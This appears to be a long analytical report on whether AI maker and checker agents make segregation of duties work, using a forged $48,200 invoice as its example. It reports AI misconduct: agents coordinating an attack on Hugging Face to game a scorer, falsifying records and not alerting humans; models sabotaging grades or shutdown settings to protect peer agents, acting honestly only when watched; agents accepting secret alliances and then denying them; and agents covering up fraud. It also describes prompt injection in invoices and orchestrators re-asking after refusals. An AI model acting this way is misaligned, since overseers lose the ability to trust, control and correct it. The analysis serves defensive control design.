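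One incident shows how two agents can miss the same problem. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January delivery. The manager praised the idea and added detail, looking up suppliers and working out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, but neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The plan ended only when another employee told them.

Anthropic says that the manager had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which it attributes to both running on the same model. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test a manager running on a different model. The two agents also talked at length in a shared channel, sometimes all night, so the manager did not judge requests from a fresh context. The manager also had sales targets, and Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made both agents too generous. Some of the customers may have deserved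 their refunds, so the approval rate doesn't show how often the manager was wrong.

Making Claudius follow a procedure helped more than the manager did. Before quoting a price or delivery time, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. The checks gave Claudius new information, whereas the manager had mostly offered another opinion from the same source.

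### The invoice in each arrangement

In the first case, one session acts in both roles. The agent has prepared the $48,200 payment and noted that the new account is confirmed. It then receives an instruction to act as the supervisor and approve or reject the payment. It checks that 100 units at $482 come to $48,200, finds the order and delivery note in its context, and reads its own note about the account. Everything agrees because the agent has already accepted the only document that could have raised a doubt, so its approval adds a second entry to the log but very little protection.

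The agent could still look up the supplier's old telephone number and arrange a call. If the supplier said that its account had not changed, even the original session might stop the payment, since outside feedback can correct a model when its own review would not. But that same session decides whether to call, and it has already treated the new account as valid. An instruction that requires a call for every new account removes that decision from the session.

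A copy starts with the proposed payment, the invoice, the order and the letter. Because it hasn't yet accepted the letter, it is more likely to flag that the supplier's account changed just before a large payment. But if it also accepts the letter because of the letterhead, it will approve the same payment.

The company can also accidentally undo the fresh start by passing along the maker's note that the account is confirmed, which puts the maker's conclusion back in the checker's context. The checker may question the note more readily because it now comes from outside, unless its instructions tell it to trust the maker. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time by default, but a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed that resistance.

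*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* argues that a grader should see records from external systems rather than an agent's account of what it did. For this invoice, those records would be the supplier's details from before the change and the telephone system's log of the confirmation call. The maker's note records only that somebody confirmed the account. The log shows that the call went to the number on the impostor's letter, which differs from the number in the supplier's earlier details. A copy that receives both records can see the mismatch even if it would have believed the letter.

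## Does a reviewer built on a different model restore independence?

A checker that runs on the same model as the maker has the same gaps in knowledge, so an obvious remedy is to run it on a different model, preferably from another developer. Software engineers tried this long ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system compares their outputs. A fault in one program then shows up as a disagreement. The method works to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

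In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable on their own, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made mistakes in the same places.

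Two language models have more in common than two of those programs, because their developers use similar designs and train them on much of the same public text. This is good reason to expect them to make some of the same mistakes, though the number is still an open question.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. The average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

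This matters whenever a company compares two models' answers to find mistakes. Suppose the maker and the checker each read the supplier's account number from a scanned letter. If both misread it, the comparison reveals the problem only when their answers differ, and when they match, the wrong number looks confirmed. At the Helm rate, comparing answers would expose only 40% of the cases where both models are wrong.

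Using another developer's model helped a little. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. Some of that may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models would both choose the right answer and be marked wrong. Still, the result suggests that if a company picks the best available model for each role, the two models' wrong answers will match more often.

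Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade another's answers, counting an answer as correct when it matched the grader's own. Every grader they tested overrated models less accurate than itself, because it graded their shared mistakes as correct. It tended to overrate models from its own family more.

Their main measure, how often two models make the same wrong decision when both are wrong, is always 100% if the only choices are to approve or reject, because each payment then has only one possible wrong decision. The company needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same payment, which the correlation φ in the joint-failure formula captures.

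### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ for nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

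The paper converts this into an effective number of judges, a statistic that survey researchers use for samples in which people resemble their neighbours. If k judges make independent errors, averaging them divides the variance of the error rate by k. If each pair of judges has a correlation of φ, the variance shrinks more slowly, by a factor of

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13, and n_eff is 2.18. Nine correlated judges reduce the random error about as much as two independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

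The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, whereas a unanimous mistake would have been extremely rare among independent judges.

Some of this correlation may arise because the models share a broader definition of contradiction than people use. They called sentences contradictory much more often than people did, and the test would count those answers as shared errors. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation (φ) was 0.44 on another test, where the models chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation on the sentence pairs from 0.39 to 0.46.

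The effective number of judges describes the noise in an average, so it applies only indirectly to a maker and a checker, where any disagreement stops the payment. The joint-failure formula applies more directly. A φ of 0.391 is close to the 0.4 used in the earlier example, where 215 of the maker's 500 errors got past the checker.

### Does another developer's model help?

Kohli found little benefit from changing developers. Pairs of models from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different developers, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.60). The estimated difference is imprecise because there were only two same-developer pairs, but later work with newer models also suggests little benefit.

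Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested six frontier models, which are among the most capable available, and five small models that anyone can download. Each model judged which of two answers was better. The errors of frontier models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

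A frontier model and a small one came close to the independence a company would want, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate. On average, the frontier models chose wrongly on 11% of the pairs and the small models on 34%. The table applies these averages to 10,000 decisions made by a frontier model, 1,100 of them wrong, and counts a decision as stopped when the checker disagrees.

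| Checker | Checker's error rate | φ | Errors stopped | Good decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, other developer | 11% | 0.42 | 568 | 568 |
| Small model | 34% | 0.07 | 622 | 2,922 |

The small model stops slightly more errors but raises five times as many false alarms. If a person has to investigate every alarm, stopping the extra 54 errors takes 2,354 additional investigations. The same trade-off appeared when Hossain and colleagues combined the two groups. They say in their introduction that the mixed panel had the highest accuracy of the combinations they tried, but in their results it scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three frontier models voting alone.

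Picking a model from another developer is a crude way to find one that differs from the first. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better method. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and used ordinary compression software to compress the answers in pairs. The software saves more space when two texts share patterns, so the saving measures how similar they are. After correcting for texts that merely use similar characters, the researchers checked whether this similarity predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

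Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared modestly fewer wrong answers beyond chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers, and the least alike pairs scored 0.086, about half as much. Differences in what the answers meant showed no such benefit on their own. This is a correlation across existing models, so a company that picks a checker this way won't necessarily halve its shared errors.

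The most recent models also fail together on longer work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code from the previous one. The agents ran on models from four developers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. If the agents had succeeded and failed independently, the expected number of chains with either result would have been less than one. As with the students' programs in 1986, much of this comes from some tasks being harder than others, but a checker that struggles with the same tasks as the maker is least useful on those tasks, where the company most needs a check.

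### Does a second model find more mistakes?

Different models make correlated but not identical errors, so a different model can find some mistakes that a copy would miss. Song used 150 planted errors to compare fresh and same-session reviews, and also paired reviews by different models. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had produced the work, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

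In the counts behind the second figure, Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Two independent reviewers with the same success rates would together have found about 64% of the errors, more than this pair did. The correlation between the two models' misses works out at 0.31, lower than most of the figures for frontier models above.

The gain over two Opus reviews may instead have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. In three fresh rounds, Opus found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so a second Opus review contributed a weaker list than GPT-5.4 did. On the 145 errors that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song therefore does not claim to have separated the effect of a different model from the effect of a more capable one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model,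 scored an F1 of 24.0% on its own when given the same request as the maker, which was lower than the original session scored reviewing itself.

The data have other problems. Another session transcribed the Opus reviews, so their records contain no raw model output, and Song therefore treats even the rounds kept in the analysis as unverified. The answer key was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the round behind the headline comparison were in English, so the keyword matching could have missed correct findings. The GPT-5.4 reviewer could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of that reviewer's findings mentioned the answer key, but that doesn't rule out access.

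With those reservations, the pattern is plausible and useful. The two models seemed to find different problems. Opus scored a higher F1 on code and GPT-5.4 on technical documents (42.1% against 24.5%). Reviewers from other developers also made mistakes of their own. About 9% of their wrong findings came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often a claim that a real feature or tool did not exist. A model that checks payments could likewise reject a genuine invoice if the supplier or product was too new to be in its training data.

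In a smaller trial, described in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had one developer's model review finished answers from another developer's model on 20 programming tasks. The reviewer raised at least one important point on eight of them. They did not compare it with a reviewer on the same model, so the trial does not show that these useful findings came from changing developers.

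### Independence without competence

A reviewer who decided every payment by coin flip would be independent of the maker but worthless as a checker, because they would stop half of the good payments along with half of the errors. Independence is valuable only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad, and current models do this poorly on difficult code.

Cuadron and Gupta tested this with finished code from the same ten models. Agents had submitted the wrong pieces as complete, but hidden tests later showed faults in them. The researchers paired each wrong piece with a correct answer to the same request by the same model, then asked all ten models to accept or reject each piece without telling them which model wrote it. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Each reviewed 2,180 pieces, half of them wrong, and on average they judged 53% correctly.

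Seven reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were strict, but they also rejected about half of the correct code. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer accepted the correct piece and rejected the wrong one.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
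| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

If 500 of a company's 10,000 invoices were wrong, a checker that rejected invoices at the rates Claude Opus 5.5 rejected code would stop 115 bad payments and 741 good ones. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, it would stop 298 bad payments and 5,548 good ones, more than half of the valid invoices. GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6% of the wrong code and 58.4% of the correct code, so its verdict carried almost no information about whether the code was correct. A manager who counted only the errors caught would still think it the safer reviewer.

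Some reviewers treated their own code differently from other models' code. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. They were stricter with other models' code but no better at telling wrong code from correct code, which weakens the argument for using a reviewer from another developer. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models' wrong code, while four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

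This finding qualifies the evidence that a copy's preference for its own writing is a minor problem. The reviewers worked in new sessions and nobody told them who had written the code, yet some were much more lenient with their own. The study does not show why. A model may favour its own style, or it may read an ambiguous request the same way twice and so conclude that its earlier answer fits. In the second case, a different model would bring a different judgment, but its reading of the request could just as easily be the wrong one.

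The test was deliberately hard. It used only faults missed by the agent that made them, and the requests had requirements that were easy to overlook. The 53% figure describes the errors that matter for a second approval, since errors the maker notices never reach the checker. It is not a general measure of how well models review code, because in the self-attribution study, models in a new session ranked good and bad repairs almost perfectly.

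Better evidence can help more than another opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge 3,241 programs by reading them. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.28, and their majority vote was right 82.4% of the time. Running each program on a fifth of its tests gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time, even though this method's errors correlated with the models' errors about as strongly as the models' errors correlated with each other. The method had an advantage because those tests were part of the answer key, but it also showed what each program did, which the models had to work out from the code. For the $48,200 invoice, the equivalent of running a test is calling the supplier's old number.

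### How independent are human checkers?

The case against a second model is weaker if people share mistakes as much as models do. Knight and Leveson's programmers did share mistakes, and two clerks trained from the same manual would probably overlook some of the same forgeries. The two available comparisons suggest that human errors are less correlated than those of models, but neither is a fair test.

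Kohli estimated how independent human labelers were on the same sentence pairs. Ten human labels per pair, drawn from the hundred available, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The average correlation was therefore roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people and 0.33 to 0.39 between models.

However, the method favours people, because the correct label was whatever most of them had chosen. A mistake shared by the majority counted as the right answer, and models that all avoided it were all marked wrong. The estimate also averages over a large pool of strangers, so it cannot measure how often a particular clerk and the supervisor who trained him would make the same mistake.

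In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for human forecasters.

These figures may not be comparable, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Since the outcome is the same for every forecaster, this definition alone raises the correlation. Two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range is a meaningful comparison only if the earlier research calculated it in the same way.

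A human checker, the usual proposal, may also share a model's biases. Spiro also found that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, human forecasters on Metaculus had overestimated and underestimated much the same kinds of events as the models did later (r = 0.87). Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The result covers only five categories of events and is too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.053), and the pattern disappeared in forecasts resolved later. The explanation is still plausible. A model that learned from human writing to find a letterhead reassuring would share that weakness with many of the people who might check its work.

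A human checker can still differ from a model in ways that these studies leave out. A supervisor who has dealt with a supplier for years may know that the owner always calls before changing anything. A model knows this only if someone has put it in the model's context. The supervisor's advantage would then come from evidence rather than judgment, and a company could give an agent the same evidence.

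### From test questions to payments

None of these studies measured two models approving payments, so any estimate for an accounts department involves some guesswork. For capable models from different developers, most of the average correlations fall between about 0.3 and 0.6. If maker and checker each failed on 5% of 10,000 invoices, correlations in that range would mean the checker missed between 168 and 310 of the maker's 500 errors. The estimate for a copy, which also came from a different kind of task, was 450 to 480. On these figures, a different model is clearly better than a copy, but it still misses roughly seven to twelve times as many errors as an independent checker would.

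Payments differ from the tests in several ways that could make the true number higher or lower. The test questions were hard enough that good models got a tenth or even a third of them wrong, while most invoices are routine. A model may read the quantity and price on an ordinary invoice so reliably that its few errors come from accidents such as a smudged digit, which two models could well read differently. The figures above may therefore be too pessimistic for arithmetic and matching.

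They are probably too optimistic for the forged letter. Unlike a test question, a well-made forgery may not contain the information a model needs to reach the right answer. Changing the model can help only if the letter contains a clue that one of the two models would notice, such as an odd phrase or a recently registered email address.

An average correlation can also hide shared failures that a thief would look for. Hossain and colleagues simulated such a failure by altering the answer key so that a group of judges with a known bias would be wrong together on up to 20% of the items. The majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the measured correlation across the whole panel fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0. A low average correlation could similarly mislead a company that tested its maker and checker on a general sample of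 invoices. The company would have to measure their joint failures separately for each type of problem, and include enough forged account changes to estimate how often both miss them.

The company also has to make sure that the second model reviews the payment. Sending work to another developer's service adds a connection that can fail. When Xu and Chen truncated the material sent to the reviewer, an earlier version of their software still recorded a completed review, even when only 1% of the text arrived. The software also recorded a completed review when the reviewing program reported a failure. In a payment log, either case would appear as an approval by an independent model, even though that model might never have received the page with the new account number.

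## Can two agents act together against the control, as colluding employees do?

A checker is useless if it colludes with the maker, even if the two make different mistakes. An employee who looks for an accomplice risks being refused or reported, but it is not clear that an agent faces either risk.

### What an accomplice costs

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the methods authorities use to make collusion risky for people and firms. One is leniency for the first conspirator to confess, which gives every conspirator reason to fear the others. For example, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a price cartel it belonged to, while the other members paid fines.

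The threat of a sanction works because a firm or an employee persists and has something to lose. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy, slightly modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so there may be no lasting agent to sanction. Penalties can work on software that is still learning. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, pricing programs learned to collude on high prices, and a large enough penalty for above-average prices nearly eliminated the collusion. But a payment agent that does not train on its own results won't learn from a penalty in this way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that agents may respond to disapproval from other agents because they learned from human text, but it treats the effect on their later conduct as unknown.

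Proposing collusion may also be less risky for an agent than for an employee. If each colleague a clerk approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him, approaching five gives him a 41% chance of being reported. An agent that sends the same proposal to five checkers risks nothing if the checkers that decline just move on to their next payment. The company could restore the risk by instructing every checker to report such proposals to a person, but only if the checkers comply.

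### Which joint failures are collusion?

Idowu and colleagues give the usual definition of collusion, in which several actors coordinate to break the rules and gain an advantage at others' expense. Two agents can wrongly approve the $48,200 payment together in at least three ways, not all of which involve coordination.

An impostor committing fraud may mislead both agents with a prompt injection in the invoice. They then fail for the same reason, but they are not colluding, any more than two employees fooled by the same forged letter would be.

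The impostor has an advantage over a dishonest clerk, though, because he can keep trying. If a planted line fools both agents once in 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, sending 100 such invoices gives him a 63% chance of at least one payment. A failed attempt does him little harm unless an agent flags it and somebody blocks the sender. Agents do sometimes flag attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies, includes a prompt injection broadcast to several agents and classes the outcome as agents identifying policy violations.

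Suppose the maker uses the comment field of the supplier's record to ask the checker to approve the payment without a phone call, and the checker does so. This is collusion, because the maker's plan depends on the checker's cooperation and both depart from the procedure. It would still be collusion if the supplier were genuine and neither agent gained anything.

Finally, the operator may tell both agents to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, and each may conclude that the deadline justifies skipping the call. If they run on the same model, they may well reach that conclusion separately. Each would have made the same decision without the other, so this is also a common failure, and the arithmetic of correlated errors applies.

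Parties can collude without exchanging messages. Firms can keep prices high by watching and matching each other, which economists call tacit collusion, and pricing programs have learned to do the same in simulations. But in both cases each party responds to the other's actions, which two agents that merely share a bad habit do not do.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs making risky choices and found that agents moved towards their partner's choice much as people did, but with little of the mutual adjustment seen between people. A checker that can see the maker's verdict might therefore drift towards it without any agreement between the two. The company can prevent this drift by withholding the verdict until the checker has recorded its own.

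Shared failures and collusion need different remedies. Better evidence, such as a call to the supplier's old number, can correct a shared failure, but it does nothing if the two agents have agreed to ignore the evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents cooperating against a restriction happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through an internal system from which they all installed software. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging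 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of an oversight in the test, many had tasks that could not be solved in the prescribed way, and they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

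The agents expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly, though OpenAI had not set up that check. This expectation, which should deter wrongdoing, instead led agents to look for ways to defeat the check by falsifying their own records.

Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for several hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

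Agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt, and METR noticed no free-riding. In the experiment on the villain's dilemma, people who needed a dishonest partner often betrayed each other, but betrayal does not seem to have hindered these agents.

A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anybody. Among people, a conspiracy usually becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. If each of the 700 agents had had an independent 1% chance of telling somebody, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been less than one in 1,000. But the chances were not independent, because most of the sessions ran on one model, and the agents had no obvious reporting channel.

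For segregation of duties, the lesson about isolation applies more widely than the lesson about hacking. The software store was not built as a channel between agents, but it became one because they could all write to it and read from it. In a payment system, a maker and a checker in separate sessions may likewise share the supplier record, an invoice comment field and a mailbox. Giving the checker a fresh session closes none of these channels.

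### Do agents refuse, report or shield one another?

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would accept a secret alliance. They offered twelve models a private message channel or secret strategic advice in two four-player games. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the alliance began only if the partner also agreed. Either could refuse without penalty.

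Although the offer described the tools as secret and unfair to the other players, ten of the twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Acceptance rates for the message channel varied greatly with the wording.

| Model | Offer called unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raised ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
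| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. This is a problem for the company because a maker trying to get the checker to skip a telephone call need not call the request unfair, and could just write "Please prioritise this supplier".

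A partner's refusal can still protect the control. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. The other players did not hear about the refusal and it had no further consequences, so a refusal like this can stop one payment without deterring another attempt.

One of the games resembles the split between a maker and a checker. A player lays cards face down and makes a claim about them, and only the next player may challenge it. When Zeng and Rudzicz gave pairs of small models a private channel, the colluding players' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their scores roughly tripled. Almost three quarters of the private messages included a promise not to challenge the partner. The larger models were tested only on whether they would accept the offer, so the experiment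 does not show how they would have played.

Agents may also protect each other without being asked. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers gave a model a task that affected another agent, such as scoring work that was designed to fail, when a failing score would lead to the other agent's shutdown. All eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, protected the other agent in at least some tests, for instance by introducing deliberate errors or changing the settings that controlled the shutdown. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent. Some models appeared to grade honestly when they thought humans were watching and altered the scores when they did not.

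When experimenters later replaced the agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models they tested protected the employee about as much, so the behavior is not necessarily specific to AI agents. A payment checker normally decides what happens to an invoice, not to the maker. The finding becomes more relevant if the company counts rejections against the maker and tells the checker that a high count will get the maker replaced.

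Asking an agent to report is harder than asking it to refuse. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents whose company's interests conflicted with the law and found that some covered up fraud and violent crime. It also notes that an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo tested whether models would secretly report crimes to the authorities but did not specify whether they should. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that agents should be able to blow the whistle, which it defines as disclosure to an outside body. A payment checker needs only permission and an instruction to send suspicious requests to a named person in the company.

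### How agents differ from dishonest employees

An agent lacks the clerk's motive of personal gain. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar point about the July incident, saying that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation problem. This makes theft somewhat less of a concern, but it also removes much of what makes human collusion difficult, because two agents do not have to divide the money or trust each other with it. An instruction to clear invoices by Friday could give both agents the same reason to bypass the control.

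A company can also record everything its agents write, which it cannot do with two employees talking over lunch. METR reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning, a kind of record that fraud investigators don't have for a clerk and his supervisor.

Records help only if somebody reads them in time and can trust them. OpenAI overlooked several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents had falsified commands or outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases found were small tests. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attackers ran on, and could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

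Asking agents whether they colluded is a poor substitute for reading the records. Zeng and Rudzicz found that some recent models denied having accepted an alliance when only their public report was visible. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, agents' accounts of who was responsible for a decision had little connection with how far they had compromised. A checker's statement that it reached its decision alone is therefore weak evidence that it did.

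In July, one agent identified the attack as malicious and refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. The veto went through the same channel as the proposals, so communication between agents does not always weaken a control. But METR found that ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did.

### From tests to ordinary approvals

Two agents handling invoices are in a very different position from the agents in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models running under reduced safeguards, some for days, in a test that required them to break into software. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its production safeguards would have detected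 the incident as unsafe. That is the company's own assessment, and the same safeguards might not flag a polite request to skip a telephone call, which looks much less alarming than an attack on another company.

The games are also very different from work in an accounts department. Players had instructions to win, and when Zeng and Rudzicz removed them, GPT-4.1's acceptance of secret advice fell from 100% to 14%. But its acceptance of the message channel stayed at 100%, so competition does not fully explain the results.

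None of this is enough to estimate how often a maker and a checker would collude over invoices. Most payments are easy to complete within the rules, so the agents have little reason to look for a way around them. The risk is probably higher when an agent must finish a task that the rules block, such as paying an overdue invoice when the supplier does not answer the phone.

A company can test its own checker on such cases. It could send the checker 300 requests to skip the call, worded neutrally and placed where a maker could write them, and count how many it refuses and how many it reports to a person. If it reports none of them, the true reporting rate is probably below 1%, and a dishonest maker could ask with little risk of being reported.

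## Do separate agent identities under one orchestrator separate the roles?

Agents with separate identities are not separate parties if a single orchestrator starts them all, writes their instructions and relays their answers. Companies usually try to keep agents apart by giving each one its own identity, an account with its own permissions and log entries. For the $48,200 invoice, a company might give separate identities to the agent that enters the payment, the agent that approves it and the agent that releases it to the bank. An auditor who lists the permissions will find that no identity holds two duties, even if the same orchestrator instructs all three agents.

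### What an identity gives an agent

Agents do need their own identities. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow permissions may read or change data it should not. If the three invoice agents shared one account, the payment software could not refuse approvals from the account that entered a payment without refusing every approval the agents made, and the log would not show which agent had acted.

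In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which issues accounts to agents, each identity has a unique number, a display name, permissions and, optionally, a sponsor (the person or group accountable for the agent). Any password or key belongs to a blueprint, a template from which a company can create many identities, and not to the identity itself. To let an agent act, the blueprint uses its credential to obtain a token, an electronic pass, and exchanges it for a second token in the agent's name.

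One of Microsoft's pages describes each agent as having its own credentials. However, Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that the system did not allow credentials to be added directly to an agent identity. This prevents an attacker from taking over an agent by attaching a new password to its identity.

However, one credential can operate many agents. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each customer's system, and whoever controls the blueprint controls them all. If the company creates its maker and checker from one blueprint, anyone who can add a secret to that blueprint can enter the payment as the maker and approve it as the checker. If the company uses a blueprint published by a software vendor, the vendor can do this too.

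The approving agent's decisions depend on its model and context. A new account changes neither, so it also does not give the agent independent judgment.

### Why the access report looks clean

The simplest access check identifies users who hold two conflicting roles. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) distinguishes static and dynamic rules for separating such roles. A static rule bars anyone who can initiate payments from authorising any payment. A dynamic rule also checks the user's ID in each transaction, so one person may hold both roles but cannot use both on the same payment.

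The three invoice agents pass under either rule, since their IDs differ and each has one role. Neither rule covers who told the approving agent to approve. The orchestrator can bring about an approval without permission to approve anything. It can tell the approving agent, "The supplier has confirmed the new account; approve unless the amounts differ," or leave the supplier's earlier bank details out of the file. If the approving agent replies in prose and the orchestrator enters the decision in the payment system, the orchestrator can record a doubtful reply as an approval.

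The orchestrator can also ask again after a refusal. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts the forged letter in one session out of five. If the sessions are independent, an orchestrator that starts a new one after each refusal, up to five in all, will get an approval 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). This can happen without anyone intending it, because programs routinely retry tasks that fail.

The same model can give different answers to the same request. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, three commercial models ruled on 150 requested computer operations, five times each, at a setting meant to minimise randomness. Repeated rulings on the same request agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Although the requests were not payments, this inconsistency is a good reason to make the first refusal final unless a person reopens the case.

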